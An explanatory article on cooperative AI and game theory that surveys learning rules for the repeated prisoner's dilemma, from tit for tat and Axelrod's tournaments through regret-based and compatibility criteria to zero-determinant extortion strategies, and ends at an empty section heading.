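# Learning rules that cooperate with their own copies and resist defectors

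## Repeated games, copies and the aims of cooperative AI

Cooperative AI studies how agents with different goals can reach outcomes that are good for all of them. One of its central problems is how to design a learning rule, a procedure that maps everything an agent has observed so far to its next action. When an agent meets a copy, meaning another agent that runs the same rule, the rule should earn both of them the rewards of cooperation. It should also avoid being exploited by a defector, an agent that takes the larger immediate payoff at the other's expense whenever it can. It is easy to design a rule that meets one of these goals, but hard to design one that meets both. The simplest game that shows this difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher designed at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

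### One round

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these numbers, the standard payoffs from here on:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for player 1, 4 for player 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4 for player 1, 0 for player 2 | 1 each |

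If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 gets one more point by defecting in either case, so defection is the better choice whatever player 1 believes about player 2. Game theorists say that defection dominates. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

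A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against a given opponent, and in a single round defection is the best response to any strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium of the single round, since in every other outcome a cooperator would gain a point by switching. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no alternative improves it for one player without making another worse off. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. An efficient outcome can still be unfair, as with the outcome of 4 and 0, which is efficient because any change would lower the lone defector's payoff.

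An agent's security value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the opponent does. An agent that cooperates with probability p earns 1 − p on average against a defector, so it guarantees itself the most by always defecting (p = 0), which gives a security value of 1.

### Many rounds

Repetition changes the incentives, because defecting today can lower a player's payoffs later. In the usual model the game goes on forever, and a payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A strategy now has to specify an action for every possible history of play, so a learning rule is a strategy too. Learning rules have a separate name because people write strategies for a game they already know, while a learning rule may start without information about the payoffs, the opponent or both, and has to gather it by playing.

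Conitzer and Oesterheld use the example of grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates with it gets 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + ... = 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects at once gets 4 and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). The first total is at least as large as the second when γ ≥ 1/3. So if both players value the next round at least a third as much as the present one, two grim triggers are in equilibrium, and they cooperate forever.

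Tit for tat is milder than grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move, so a defector who resumes cooperating gets cooperation back one round later. Under the standard payoffs, the threshold is again one third. But its threat is less credible than grim trigger's. After one stray defection, two copies of tit for tat take turns exploiting each other and average about 2 each, and a patient player whose turn it is to retaliate would do better to cooperate instead. A pair of tit for tats is therefore not subgame perfect, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, meaning that it does not remain an equilibrium after every possible history.

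All of this requires that the game have no known last round. If both players know which round is last, they both defect in it because neither can be punished afterwards. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The folk theorem, really a family of theorems, describes what else patient players can sustain. It covers any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its security value, the level to which the others could hold it down, which is 1 here. Mutual cooperation qualifies, and so does an arrangement in which both cooperate in odd rounds and player 1 alone defects in even ones, for averages of 3.5 and 1.5. Player 2 accepts this because the alternative is an average of 1. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Repetition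 therefore makes cooperation possible without making it likely, and two agents that each aim for the equilibrium they prefer may fail to reach any equilibrium. This is the problem of equilibrium selection. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms settle on mutual defection in experiments with repeated games.

The long-run average payoff per round of four simple strategies, each playing a patient match without errors, looks like this:

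| Payoff to the strategy on the left | vs always cooperate | vs always defect | vs tit for tat | vs grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The diagonal shows the results of self-play, in which a rule plays against its copy. Tit for tat and grim trigger earn 3 there, and they earn 1 against a permanent defector, which is the most any strategy can earn against it. These decades-old strategies meet both goals, but they rely on what their designers already knew: the payoffs, which of the two actions was cooperative, and that 3 each was the outcome to aim for. An agent in an unfamiliar game does not start with this knowledge.

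### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. People submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a lone defector scoring 5 rather than 4. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second had 63 strategies. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. Axelrod attributed its success to the fact that it was simple, never defected first, retaliated against defection, forgave afterwards and did not try to outscore its opponent.

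Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the tournament's surviving Fortran code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate version of tit for tat that stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile, won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could well have had a different winner. Entrants had read the results of the first tournament, many wrote programs to cooperate with tit for tat, and the average rate of cooperation was 75%. When Knight and colleagues put the old entries into a field of 272 strategies, the best of them (Borufsen's) came 16th, and eleven of the strategies ahead of it had been trained by machine rather than written by hand.

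The tournaments showed that a program can do well for itself by reciprocating, without outscoring its opponent in any match. They are weaker evidence about which rules cooperate with their copies and resist defectors. A tournament score is an average over all the programs that enter, and in the second tournament a copy was one opponent among more than sixty. Tit for tat still came first when Knight and colleagues left out the matches between copies.

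### Copies with different owners

For AI agents that proportion could be very different. Software is easy to duplicate, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the high cost of training a system over millions of instances. Many people then hand their affairs to the same few models. For example, a buyer and a seller might each leave the haggling over a used car to an assistant and happen to pick the same product. The two assistants would run the same learning rule, but one would bargain for a low price and the other for a high one.

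Copies of an agent do not necessarily have a common interest. Hammond and colleagues say that agents have a common interest only if they rank the outcomes identically. Two agents that both want the only prize do not, because each prefers the outcome in which it wins. Copies that serve different owners are usually in the same position.

Some decision theorists think an agent that knows it faces a copy has a reason to cooperate even in a single round. The copy will probably make the same choice, so the realistic outcomes are 3 points each if the agent cooperates and 1 each if it defects. This argument follows evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what an agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. Causal decision theorists reply that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's, and that defection still scores one point more whatever the copy does. Philosophers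 have argued about this since 1969. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build a learning agent that reasons in either way. A rule that can establish cooperation through repeated play can be developed without settling the debate.

The case for studying encounters between copies with different owners rests partly on a forecast that these encounters will become more common. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for research proposals, describes most current multi-agent systems as teams under a single actor, with mixed populations only beginning to appear.

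### Why the two demands pull apart

A program that cooperates readily gives opponents who notice this a chance to exploit it. For example, Danny Champion's program, which came second in Axelrod's own run of the second tournament, cooperates for ten rounds whatever happens and plays tit for tat for the next fifteen. After that it defects only if the opponent has just defected, has cooperated in fewer than 60% of all rounds, and also loses a random draw. An opponent that knows this can then defect in four rounds out of ten indefinitely without retaliation. Under the standard payoffs, it would average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 per round during this phase, while Champion's program would average 1.8. The program still came second because few entrants had set out to exploit it. The reward for finding a weakness in a well-known rule is much larger once many people rely on it.

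A wary rule can fail to cooperate with its own copy. A version of tit for tat that opens with defection but is otherwise unchanged scores one point more in total than the original against a permanent defector. Against its copy, it defects forever, because each player keeps repeating the other's defection, and it earns 1 point per round where the original earns 3. Less crude rules can have the same problem, because a copy that is testing its opponent looks just like a defector while the test lasts. A rule that punishes what it sees will therefore punish its copy for being equally careful.

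A cooperative rule still needs to be wary of defectors, because owners choose their own agents and may not all adopt it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course, asks students to imagine picking their own assistant. It expects most people and companies to prefer one that negotiates good deals and protects their interests over one that always puts the common good first. Hammond and colleagues write that an intervention that relies on everyone using the same learning algorithm is unlikely to help if self-interested developers build their agents independently. A rule therefore has to be worth deploying even when nobody else has adopted it. The same course notes that how to formally define a cooperative agent is still a research question.

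### The research programme

Allan Dafoe and seven co-authors set the field's agenda in 2020 with a paper on situations in which agents could raise their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (2025), where co-author Kate Larson teaches, list four ingredients of cooperation: understanding others' behaviour and preferences, communication, the ability to make credible promises, and institutions that reinforce the other three. A shorter article, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", followed in *Nature* in 2021. The 2020 paper led to a $15 million foundation, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a page on the Centre for the Governance of AI's site. This is the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit funded by the Center for Emerging Risk Research, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry. The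 foundation lists among its early grants $500,000 for a laboratory under Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University.

Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld published their own agenda in 2023. They argue that the field needs new game theory because AI agents can do things that people cannot, such as read each other's code or meet their own copies. They also use an example to argue that aligning each agent with human wishes would not be enough. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part, and people care only about the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower number, or 2 if they tie. If both pick 7, each receives 9. An agent that drops to 6 receives 10. The other then gains by dropping to 5, and so on, until they reach the only equilibrium, where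 both pick 0, each gets 2 and the service is worthless. Typical learning algorithms that optimize only their own payoff would end up there.

The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues examines how groups of agents fail. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, such as two cars that follow incompatible conventions for giving way. Conflict covers every outcome that is not Pareto efficient among agents whose goals partly overlap, so mutual defection counts as conflict even if no agent is hostile. Collusion is cooperation that other people have reason not to want, for instance between the pricing programs of rival firms. A rule that cooperates with its copies is a remedy for conflict, but it could also lead to collusion if rival firms used it to set prices.

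By late 2026, money and attention had moved towards large populations of agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a $10 million fund in June, together with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The funders expect that millions of agents from different organisations will soon interact. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in the autumn. The fund has four priorities: testbeds, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment, and oversight. The design of learning rules is not named among them, but a trustworthy way to establish identity would directly affect whether an agent can tell that it faces a copy. The Cooperative AI Foundation also appointed its first CEO, Brigit Goebelbecker from the UK AI Security Institute, to start in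 October (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

Older questions, such as equilibrium selection, also remain open. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), Oesterheld spoke on this topic at the school in Toronto in August 2026 and proposed looking for interventions that improve the outcome without anyone having to predict which equilibrium the agents will choose.

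## What a learning rule can be required to achieve

Tit for tat cooperates with its copy and resists defectors in a game whose payoffs its designer knew. If a rule has to work in many games, cooperation and resistance to defectors must be defined without mentioning particular actions. Researchers have proposed several such definitions, mostly for agents that know the payoffs and see each other's moves but not each other's strategies.

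### Settling on a best response

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two requirements for learning rules in 2002. Both concern stationary strategies, which draw an action from the same probability distribution in every round. Rationality means that if the other players settle on stationary strategies, the learner settles on a stationary best response to them. Convergence means that the learner always settles on a stationary strategy. No learner can meet both requirements against every opponent, so Bowling and Veloso focused on convergence in self-play.

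Together, the requirements rule out lasting cooperation between copies in the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies settle on stationary strategies that are best responses to each other in the single round. They therefore play a Nash equilibrium of that round, and the only one is mutual defection. Two copies of tit for tat earn 3 each, but tit for tat is not stationary. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), object that the requirements constrain how an agent plays when they should constrain what it earns.

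The requirements also don't protect a learner against an opponent that keeps changing its strategy. Yu-Han Chang and Leslie Kaelbling built such an opponent to exploit Bowling and Veloso's own algorithm. *Joint Action Learners in Competitive Stochastic Games*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis (Parashkevov, 2007), describes how it works. The program plays one strategy until the learner adopts a best response, switches to a strategy that does well against that response, and starts again when the learner adapts. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the program's total winnings grew without limit.

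### Having no regret

The game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed a different pair of requirements in 1995. Safety means that the learner's average payoff is at least its security value. Consistency means that, against opponents that draw each move independently from a fixed distribution, the learner does at least as well as the best response to the observed frequencies of their moves. Universal consistency extends this requirement to every opponent and implies safety.

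Universal consistency amounts to having no regret, as Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) note in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* Suppose that the learner has played a₁, ..., a_T and the opponent b₁, ..., b_T, and write u for the learner's payoff. Its regret about a fixed action a is

R(a) = [u(a, b₁) − u(a₁, b₁)] + ... + [u(a, b_T) − u(a_T, b_T)].

The learner's total regret is the largest R(a) over all its actions. A rule has no regret if this total, divided by T, falls to zero or below in the long run against every opponent.

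Under the standard payoffs, cooperating earns one point less in that round than defecting would, so a learner's regret equals the number of rounds in which it has cooperated. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must therefore shrink toward zero.

Over 100 rounds against tit for tat, a learner that always cooperates earns 300 points. Its regret is 100, because defecting against those same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 400. The regret formula holds the opponent's moves fixed, even though tit for tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. A learner that always defects earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 103, and has no regret. A no-regret learner facing tit for tat ends up with 1 point a round when it could have earned 3, and two no-regret learners facing each other also end up with 1 each.

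Powers and Shoham trace this blind spot to the setting for which game theorists designed the criterion. In a large population, one player's move hardly affects how others play later. Between two players it can matter a great deal, and Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning can't be separated from teaching. They give an example in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other Left or Right:

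| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 for the row player, 0 for the column player | 3 for the row player, 2 for the column player |
| **Down** | 2 for the row player, 1 for the column player | 4 for the row player, 0 for the column player |

Down earns the row player one point more than Up in either column. But an attentive column player learns to answer constant Down with Left, which gives the row player 2, and constant Up with Right, which gives it 3. The no-regret requirement rules out constant Up, even though it earns more, because Down would have scored higher against the same column choices.

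### Regret that counts the opponent's reactions

An obvious fix is to compare the learner's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it. Researchers call this measure policy regret and the older one external regret. In the 100 rounds with tit for tat, permanent cooperation would have earned 300, so the permanent cooperator has a policy regret of 0 and the permanent defector has one of 197. No strategy against tit for tat keeps both kinds of regret low in the long run. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some environments, low regret of either kind implies high regret of the other.

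They also found that the conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that respond only slightly to the last few moves. Both players then have low policy regret as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such algorithms still learn to defect, and neither has any policy regret because the other would barely react to a spell of cooperation.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies policy regret to games in which players see only part of the situation. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026), Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues compare the learner with strategies that respond to the history of play and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure. They also prove that no learner can keep this regret low unless the comparison strategies change slowly and neither those strategies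 nor the opponents have perfect memory.

These measures no longer penalise cooperation, but they don't require it. Defecting is the best response to a permanent defector, so two permanent defectors have no regret under any of these measures.

### No rule is optimal against everyone

No learning rule can meet the simplest requirement, which is to play a best response to every opponent. For example, two opponents might both cooperate in the first round. One then cooperates forever if the learner's first move was to cooperate, and defects forever if it was not. The other does the opposite. The learner has to make its first move before it can tell them apart, and either move would make one of them defect forever.

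From the second round on, the learner's best move against either opponent is to defect. Defecting earns it 4 a round if its first move was the right one and 1 a round if it was not. A learner that cooperates in the first round with probability p therefore averages 1 + 3p a round against the opponent that rewards cooperation and 4 − 3p against the one that rewards defection. At p = 1/2 it averages 2.5 against each, and any other p lowers one of the averages. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) makes the same point with grim trigger and its mirror image.

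Such opponents never forgive, but excluding them does not solve the problem. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. In their game, a learner and a partner each pick one of N actions, and the learner earns 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. The partner is forgiving in that, if the learner commits to an action for good, the learner's long-run average payoff does not depend on anything that happened earlier.

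For any learning algorithm, there is a forgiving partner with which it does badly. If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the algorithm has almost certainly settled, and from then on matches only the action on which it was least likely to settle. If the algorithm never stops exploring, the partner plays at random until the algorithm has stayed with an action for longer than it is ever likely to, and then begins to match. The algorithm almost always switches too early and averages about 1/N, where N is the number of actions, when staying would have earned it 1. If chance determines whether the algorithm ever settles, a mixture of the two constructions provides the partner. With ten actions, the shortfall for any algorithm can be at least about 0.32 per round.

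The proof relies on a partner tailored to the learner's algorithm, which the learner is unlikely to meet by accident. For algorithms whose settling depends on chance, the partner may even be impossible to run on a computer. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable forgiving partner.

### Targeted optimality, compatibility and safety

Powers and Shoham's answer in 2004 was to require a best response only to a chosen class of opponents, and something weaker for everyone else. The designer names the target class. For any margin ε and any probability of failure δ, both above zero, there must be a number of rounds T₀ after which the learner meets these guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ:

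| Requirement | Opponent | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted optimality | Any member of the target class | At least the payoff of a best response to that opponent, minus ε |
| Compatibility | A copy | At least the player's lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that is Pareto efficient among the Nash equilibria, minus ε |
| Safety | Anyone | At least the security value, minus ε |

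T₀ must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes and the range of payoffs, which excludes rules that succeed only after an extremely long time.

These guarantees concern payoffs and don't restrict how the learner plays. Powers and Shoham considered dropping compatibility and adding the rule to its own target class, so that each copy would have to play a best response to the other. They decided this requirement was too weak, because two strategies can be best responses to each other and still earn very little, and a designer who controls both sides can aim for higher payoffs.

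Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma nevertheless satisfies their compatibility requirement, because the requirement refers to equilibria of the single round. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, call the requirement too weak in this game. If the target class consists of stationary opponents, as it does for the algorithm in the 2004 paper, a strategy that always defects meets all three requirements here. It gets 1 + 3q against an opponent that cooperates with probability q, the most any strategy can get. It gets 1 against its copy and at least 1 against any opponent. The same paper criticizes Bowling and Veloso's requirements because tit for tat gets 3 in self-play.

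Using the equilibria of the repeated game instead would not help. In some efficient equilibria, one player gets barely more than 1 while the other gets almost 3.67, and the requirement uses the lowest payoff. Two copies that each get barely more than 1 would therefore meet it, although both could have had 3. This happens because the requirement applies to each copy's payoff separately.

### Efficient self-play

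Powers, Shoham and Vu corrected this in 2007. They require that, in self-play, the two copies' average payoffs be Pareto efficient among the game's possible outcomes, up to a margin ε. They call this auto-compatibility. A rule that always defects now fails, because both copies could have earned 3. Together with safety, the requirement allows any efficient division in which each copy gets at least 1, from 3.67 and 1, through 3 each, to 1 and 3.67.

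It does not determine which of these divisions the copies should choose. DiGiovanni and Zell describe a stricter standard, the egalitarian bargaining solution, which makes the smaller of the two gains over the security value as large as possible. Under the standard payoffs, this gives each player 3.

The 2007 criterion also allows for early mistakes. Against a member of the target class, the learner must match the best response still available after an initial period of exploration. The requirement is therefore no longer impossible to meet against an opponent that defects forever after one wrong move. The full version, guarded optimality, covers any number of players. Those who use the rule must reach an efficient outcome among those they can enforce, even if everyone outside both their group and the target class conspires against them.

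Efficient self-play is incompatible with having no external regret. Two copies that cooperate throughout each earn 3 per round but have a regret of one point per round. Powers and colleagues therefore drop the no-regret requirement. They also show that safety can conflict with learning equilibrium, in which no owner gains by deploying a different rule.

Tit for tat fails their criterion if the target class includes stationary opponents, because it earns 3 against an agent that always cooperates, while a best response would earn 4. A rule that meets the criterion cooperates with its copies and exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally. The algorithms in the 2007 paper do this by first testing what kind of opponent they face. If the target class includes tit for tat, the rule must also learn to cooperate with it, because cooperation is the best response. The choice of target class therefore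 determines much of how a rule treats strangers.

### No regret together with compatibility

Other researchers keep the no-regret requirement and look for a form of compatibility that fits it. In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) call an agent socially intelligent if it is consistent with every partner and compatible with a copy of itself. An agent is consistent if its average external regret after T rounds is at most ε with high probability. It is compatible with its copy if their average payoffs do not both fall noticeably short of those in some efficient equilibrium of the single-round game.

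Loftin and colleagues show how to build such agents. The agent begins by playing its part of an agreed equilibrium and tracks its regret. If its regret passes a threshold, it switches permanently to a no-regret algorithm. Two copies almost never switch, because playing an equilibrium of the single round produces hardly any regret. With any other partner, the agent switches early enough to keep its total regret within bounds.

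Compatibility helps in games where the single round has both good and bad equilibria. Suppose two players with identical interests get 2 each for meeting at one place, 1 each for meeting at another and nothing for missing each other. Both meetings are equilibria, and compatibility requires the copies to choose the better one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium the copies can agree on is mutual defection, so socially intelligent agents get 1 each from their copies. A cleverer construction would not change this as long as the agents have to be consistent, because every cooperative move adds a point of regret. Loftin and colleagues also offer a weaker form of consistency, which compares the agent with fictitious play, a method that best-responds to the past frequencies of the partner's moves, but fictitious play also defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

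### When the other player's payoffs are hidden

A copy that works for a different owner may have reason to keep its payoffs private. A learner playing against it can still work out its own security value, so it can still achieve safety. But, as DiGiovanni and Zell point out, the learner cannot calculate an efficient outcome in advance, and it may not know which of its actions would punish the other player.

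Parashkevov wanted learning in this setting to be stable, meaning that if the opponent plays its part of a Nash equilibrium, the learner should settle on the matching part, so that the opponent has no reason to change. He proved in his thesis that no learner can always do this without seeing the opponent's payoffs.

The proof compares rock-paper-scissors with a variant in which only the opponent's payoffs differ. In both games, the opponent's equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. The learner's equilibrium strategy is the same in the ordinary game, but in the variant it is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper a quarter and scissors half. The learner sees the same moves and receives the same payoffs in both games, so it cannot determine from experience which strategy to adopt.

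The argument holds, but it has little bearing on the goals set out here. It assumes hidden payoffs and concerns the strategy the learner settles on. That strategy does not affect the learner's average payoff, which is always zero against an opponent that plays each move a third of the time. Parashkevov writes after the proof that safety is not always achievable, but he must mean stability, since he then adopts safety as one of his three criteria. The result does not prevent a rule from both cooperating with its copies and guaranteeing its security value.

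### Whether self-play needs a criterion of its own

Shoham and colleagues ask why so much research is limited to self-play, and whether the reason is merely technical convenience. Parashkevov doubts that convergence in self-play is worth much, since it does not show that a learner will play well against other opponents. Both complaints are fair when self-play is the main test, as it is in Bowling and Veloso's convergence criterion, but they are weaker against a criterion that also sets standards for play against other opponents.

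DiGiovanni and Zell argue for a separate criterion for play between copies because several people may adopt the same algorithm, and each will want it to earn as much as cooperation allows. Another reason is that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two permanent defectors are best responses to each other, and so are two patient grim triggers. Requiring a best response therefore cannot distinguish a payoff of 1 each from 3 each, but a requirement on the joint payoff can. Such a requirement is also reasonable because the designer decides how both copies play.

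How long the copies take to reach that result matters too. DiGiovanni and Zell found almost no guarantees about how much copies lose while they are still coordinating, and the exceptions lacked proof that the rule also does well against simple opponents of other kinds.

A greater weakness is that a rule can pass the self-play test without being able to cooperate with anything else. It could open with an arbitrary sequence of moves as a secret code and cooperate only with opponents that play the same sequence. A rival product that was equally willing to cooperate would not play the code, and an updated version of the same product might not either. Loftin and colleagues therefore define compatibility for whole classes of agents, of which a rule and its copy are the smallest case, but each class can still have its own code. They conclude that an agent able to cooperate with every socially intelligent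 agent could also cooperate with every consistent agent, which Loftin and Oliehoek had earlier shown to be impossible in general.

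## Rules with short memories: reciprocity under errors and selection

The oldest rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma choose each move based on the previous one or two rounds. They are simple enough that their average payoffs can be calculated exactly. Under the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player three. A player that cooperates in a share x of the rounds, against an opponent that cooperates in a share y, therefore averages 1 − x + 3y points per round.

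### Tit for tat with errors

Tit for tat defects exactly when the opponent defected in the previous round, so at any point in a match the opponent has defected either as often as tit for tat or once more. The opponent's lead therefore never exceeds 4 points, and tit for tat's total never falls more than one point short of the security value of 1 per round. This shortfall is negligible over a long match, so tit for tat is safe.

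Two copies of tit for tat do less well together once players make mistakes. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, consider implementation errors, in which a player intends one move but makes the other, and both players see the move actually made. One such error during mutual cooperation makes the copies take turns exploiting each other, which earns them an average of 2 each per round. This alternation lasts until the next error, which is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or produce mutual defection. Mutual defection also lasts until an error, which starts the alternation again. In the long run, the copies spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection, so they average 2 each. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social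 dilemmas*, point out that two players choosing at random would do just as well.

Making errors rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because the bad spells become longer along with the good ones. It does help in shorter matches. If each player errs once in 10,000 moves, two copies will probably get through a few hundred rounds without an error.

Tit for tat has another weakness in large populations. Without errors, it earns the same as an agent that always cooperates, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players. Once these cooperators are common, defectors can invade by exploiting them.

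### Win-stay lose-shift and generous tit for tat

Win-stay lose-shift keeps its previous move if that move earned 3 or 4 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. Suppose two copies are cooperating and player 1 defects by mistake. Player 1 earns 4 and keeps defecting, while player 2 earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch, so they are cooperating again two rounds after the error.

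Against a constant defector, the same rule keeps switching between cooperation, which earns it 0, and defection, which earns it 1. It averages 0.5, half the security value, while the defector averages 2.5. A self-interested opponent would prefer the 3 it could get by cooperating, but safety has to hold against every opponent, including a spiteful or badly designed one.

Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the opponent has cooperated, and after a defection it cooperates with some probability q. The designer has to keep q low enough to make defection unprofitable. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for the player it exploits. Then q must stay below the smaller of

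1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

Under the standard payoffs both expressions equal 2/3. An opponent who defects saves one point but lowers the chance of receiving cooperation in the next round from 1 to q, and so loses 3(1 − q) points on average. The loss exceeds the saving if q is below 2/3.

Generous tit for tat cooperates with a constant defector in a share q of the rounds, so it earns 1 − q a round. When q is near its upper limit of 2/3, it earns only about 0.33, while the defector earns almost 3. A much smaller q is enough to restore cooperation after errors. If 1% of moves go wrong, two copies with q = 0.1 average about 2.83 each, compared with 2.97 at q = 2/3, and each would still earn 0.9 against a constant defector. q can be smaller when errors are rarer. Generous tit for tat can therefore come close to meeting both demands, and with a small enough q it would count as safe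 under Powers and Shoham's definition, which allows a small margin.

Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Because this rule doesn't involve chance, its leniency is predictable. An opponent that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 3.5 per round, while tit for two tats averages 1.5.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, show that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does and however much it remembers. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies because the player chooses its cooperation probabilities to make a certain determinant in the proof equal zero.

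An extortionate strategy is a zero-determinant strategy that claims a fixed multiple of the other player's gains. Under the standard payoffs, it enforces

(own average − 1) = χ × (opponent's average − 1),

where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. One strategy with χ = 3 is easy to describe: defect after a defection, and cooperate with probability 0.6 after a cooperation. If the opponent cooperates in a share y of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6y. The extortioner then averages 1 − 0.6y + 3y = 1 + 2.4y, and the opponent averages 1 − y + 1.8y = 1 + 0.8y. The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always three times the opponent's.

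The opponent still does best by cooperating in every round, which earns it 1.8 and the extortioner 3.4. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that improved its payoff in small steps against an extortioner with χ = 5, in a game where a lone defector earns 5. In each of the ten runs they show, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and earned an average of 1.59, while the extortioner earned 3.94.

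An opponent that understands the situation can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, and people seem to do something like this. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against a computer program. Full cooperation earned the most against both a generous version of the program and a strongly extortionate one. Against the generous version, people's cooperation rose from about 31% at the start to 85.4% in the last three rounds. Against the extortionate version, it stayed at about a third. The difference disappeared in experiments where people knew they were playing a computer, which suggests that those who didn't know were objecting to unfair treatment.

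Extortion is safe, since the extortioner never averages less than 1, but it fails completely in self-play. If each of two copies must gain three times as much above 1 as the other, neither can gain anything. In the example, each copy must cooperate 0.6 times as often as the other, so neither cooperates at all and both earn 1.

For the same reason, extortion does badly under natural selection, where a successful strategy meets more copies of itself as it spreads. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion's prospects improve significantly if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, because extortioners then never meet each other. According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), zero-determinant strategies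 can also be evolutionarily stable if they can identify one another and adjust their play.

A generous zero-determinant strategy accepts the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. Generous tit for tat is such a strategy under the standard payoffs. If it cooperates after a defection with probability q = 1/3, its average payoff falls 7/3 points below the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 for each point the opponent's average falls below 3. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that generous strategies dominate in all but the smallest evolving populations and can displace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy.

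### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

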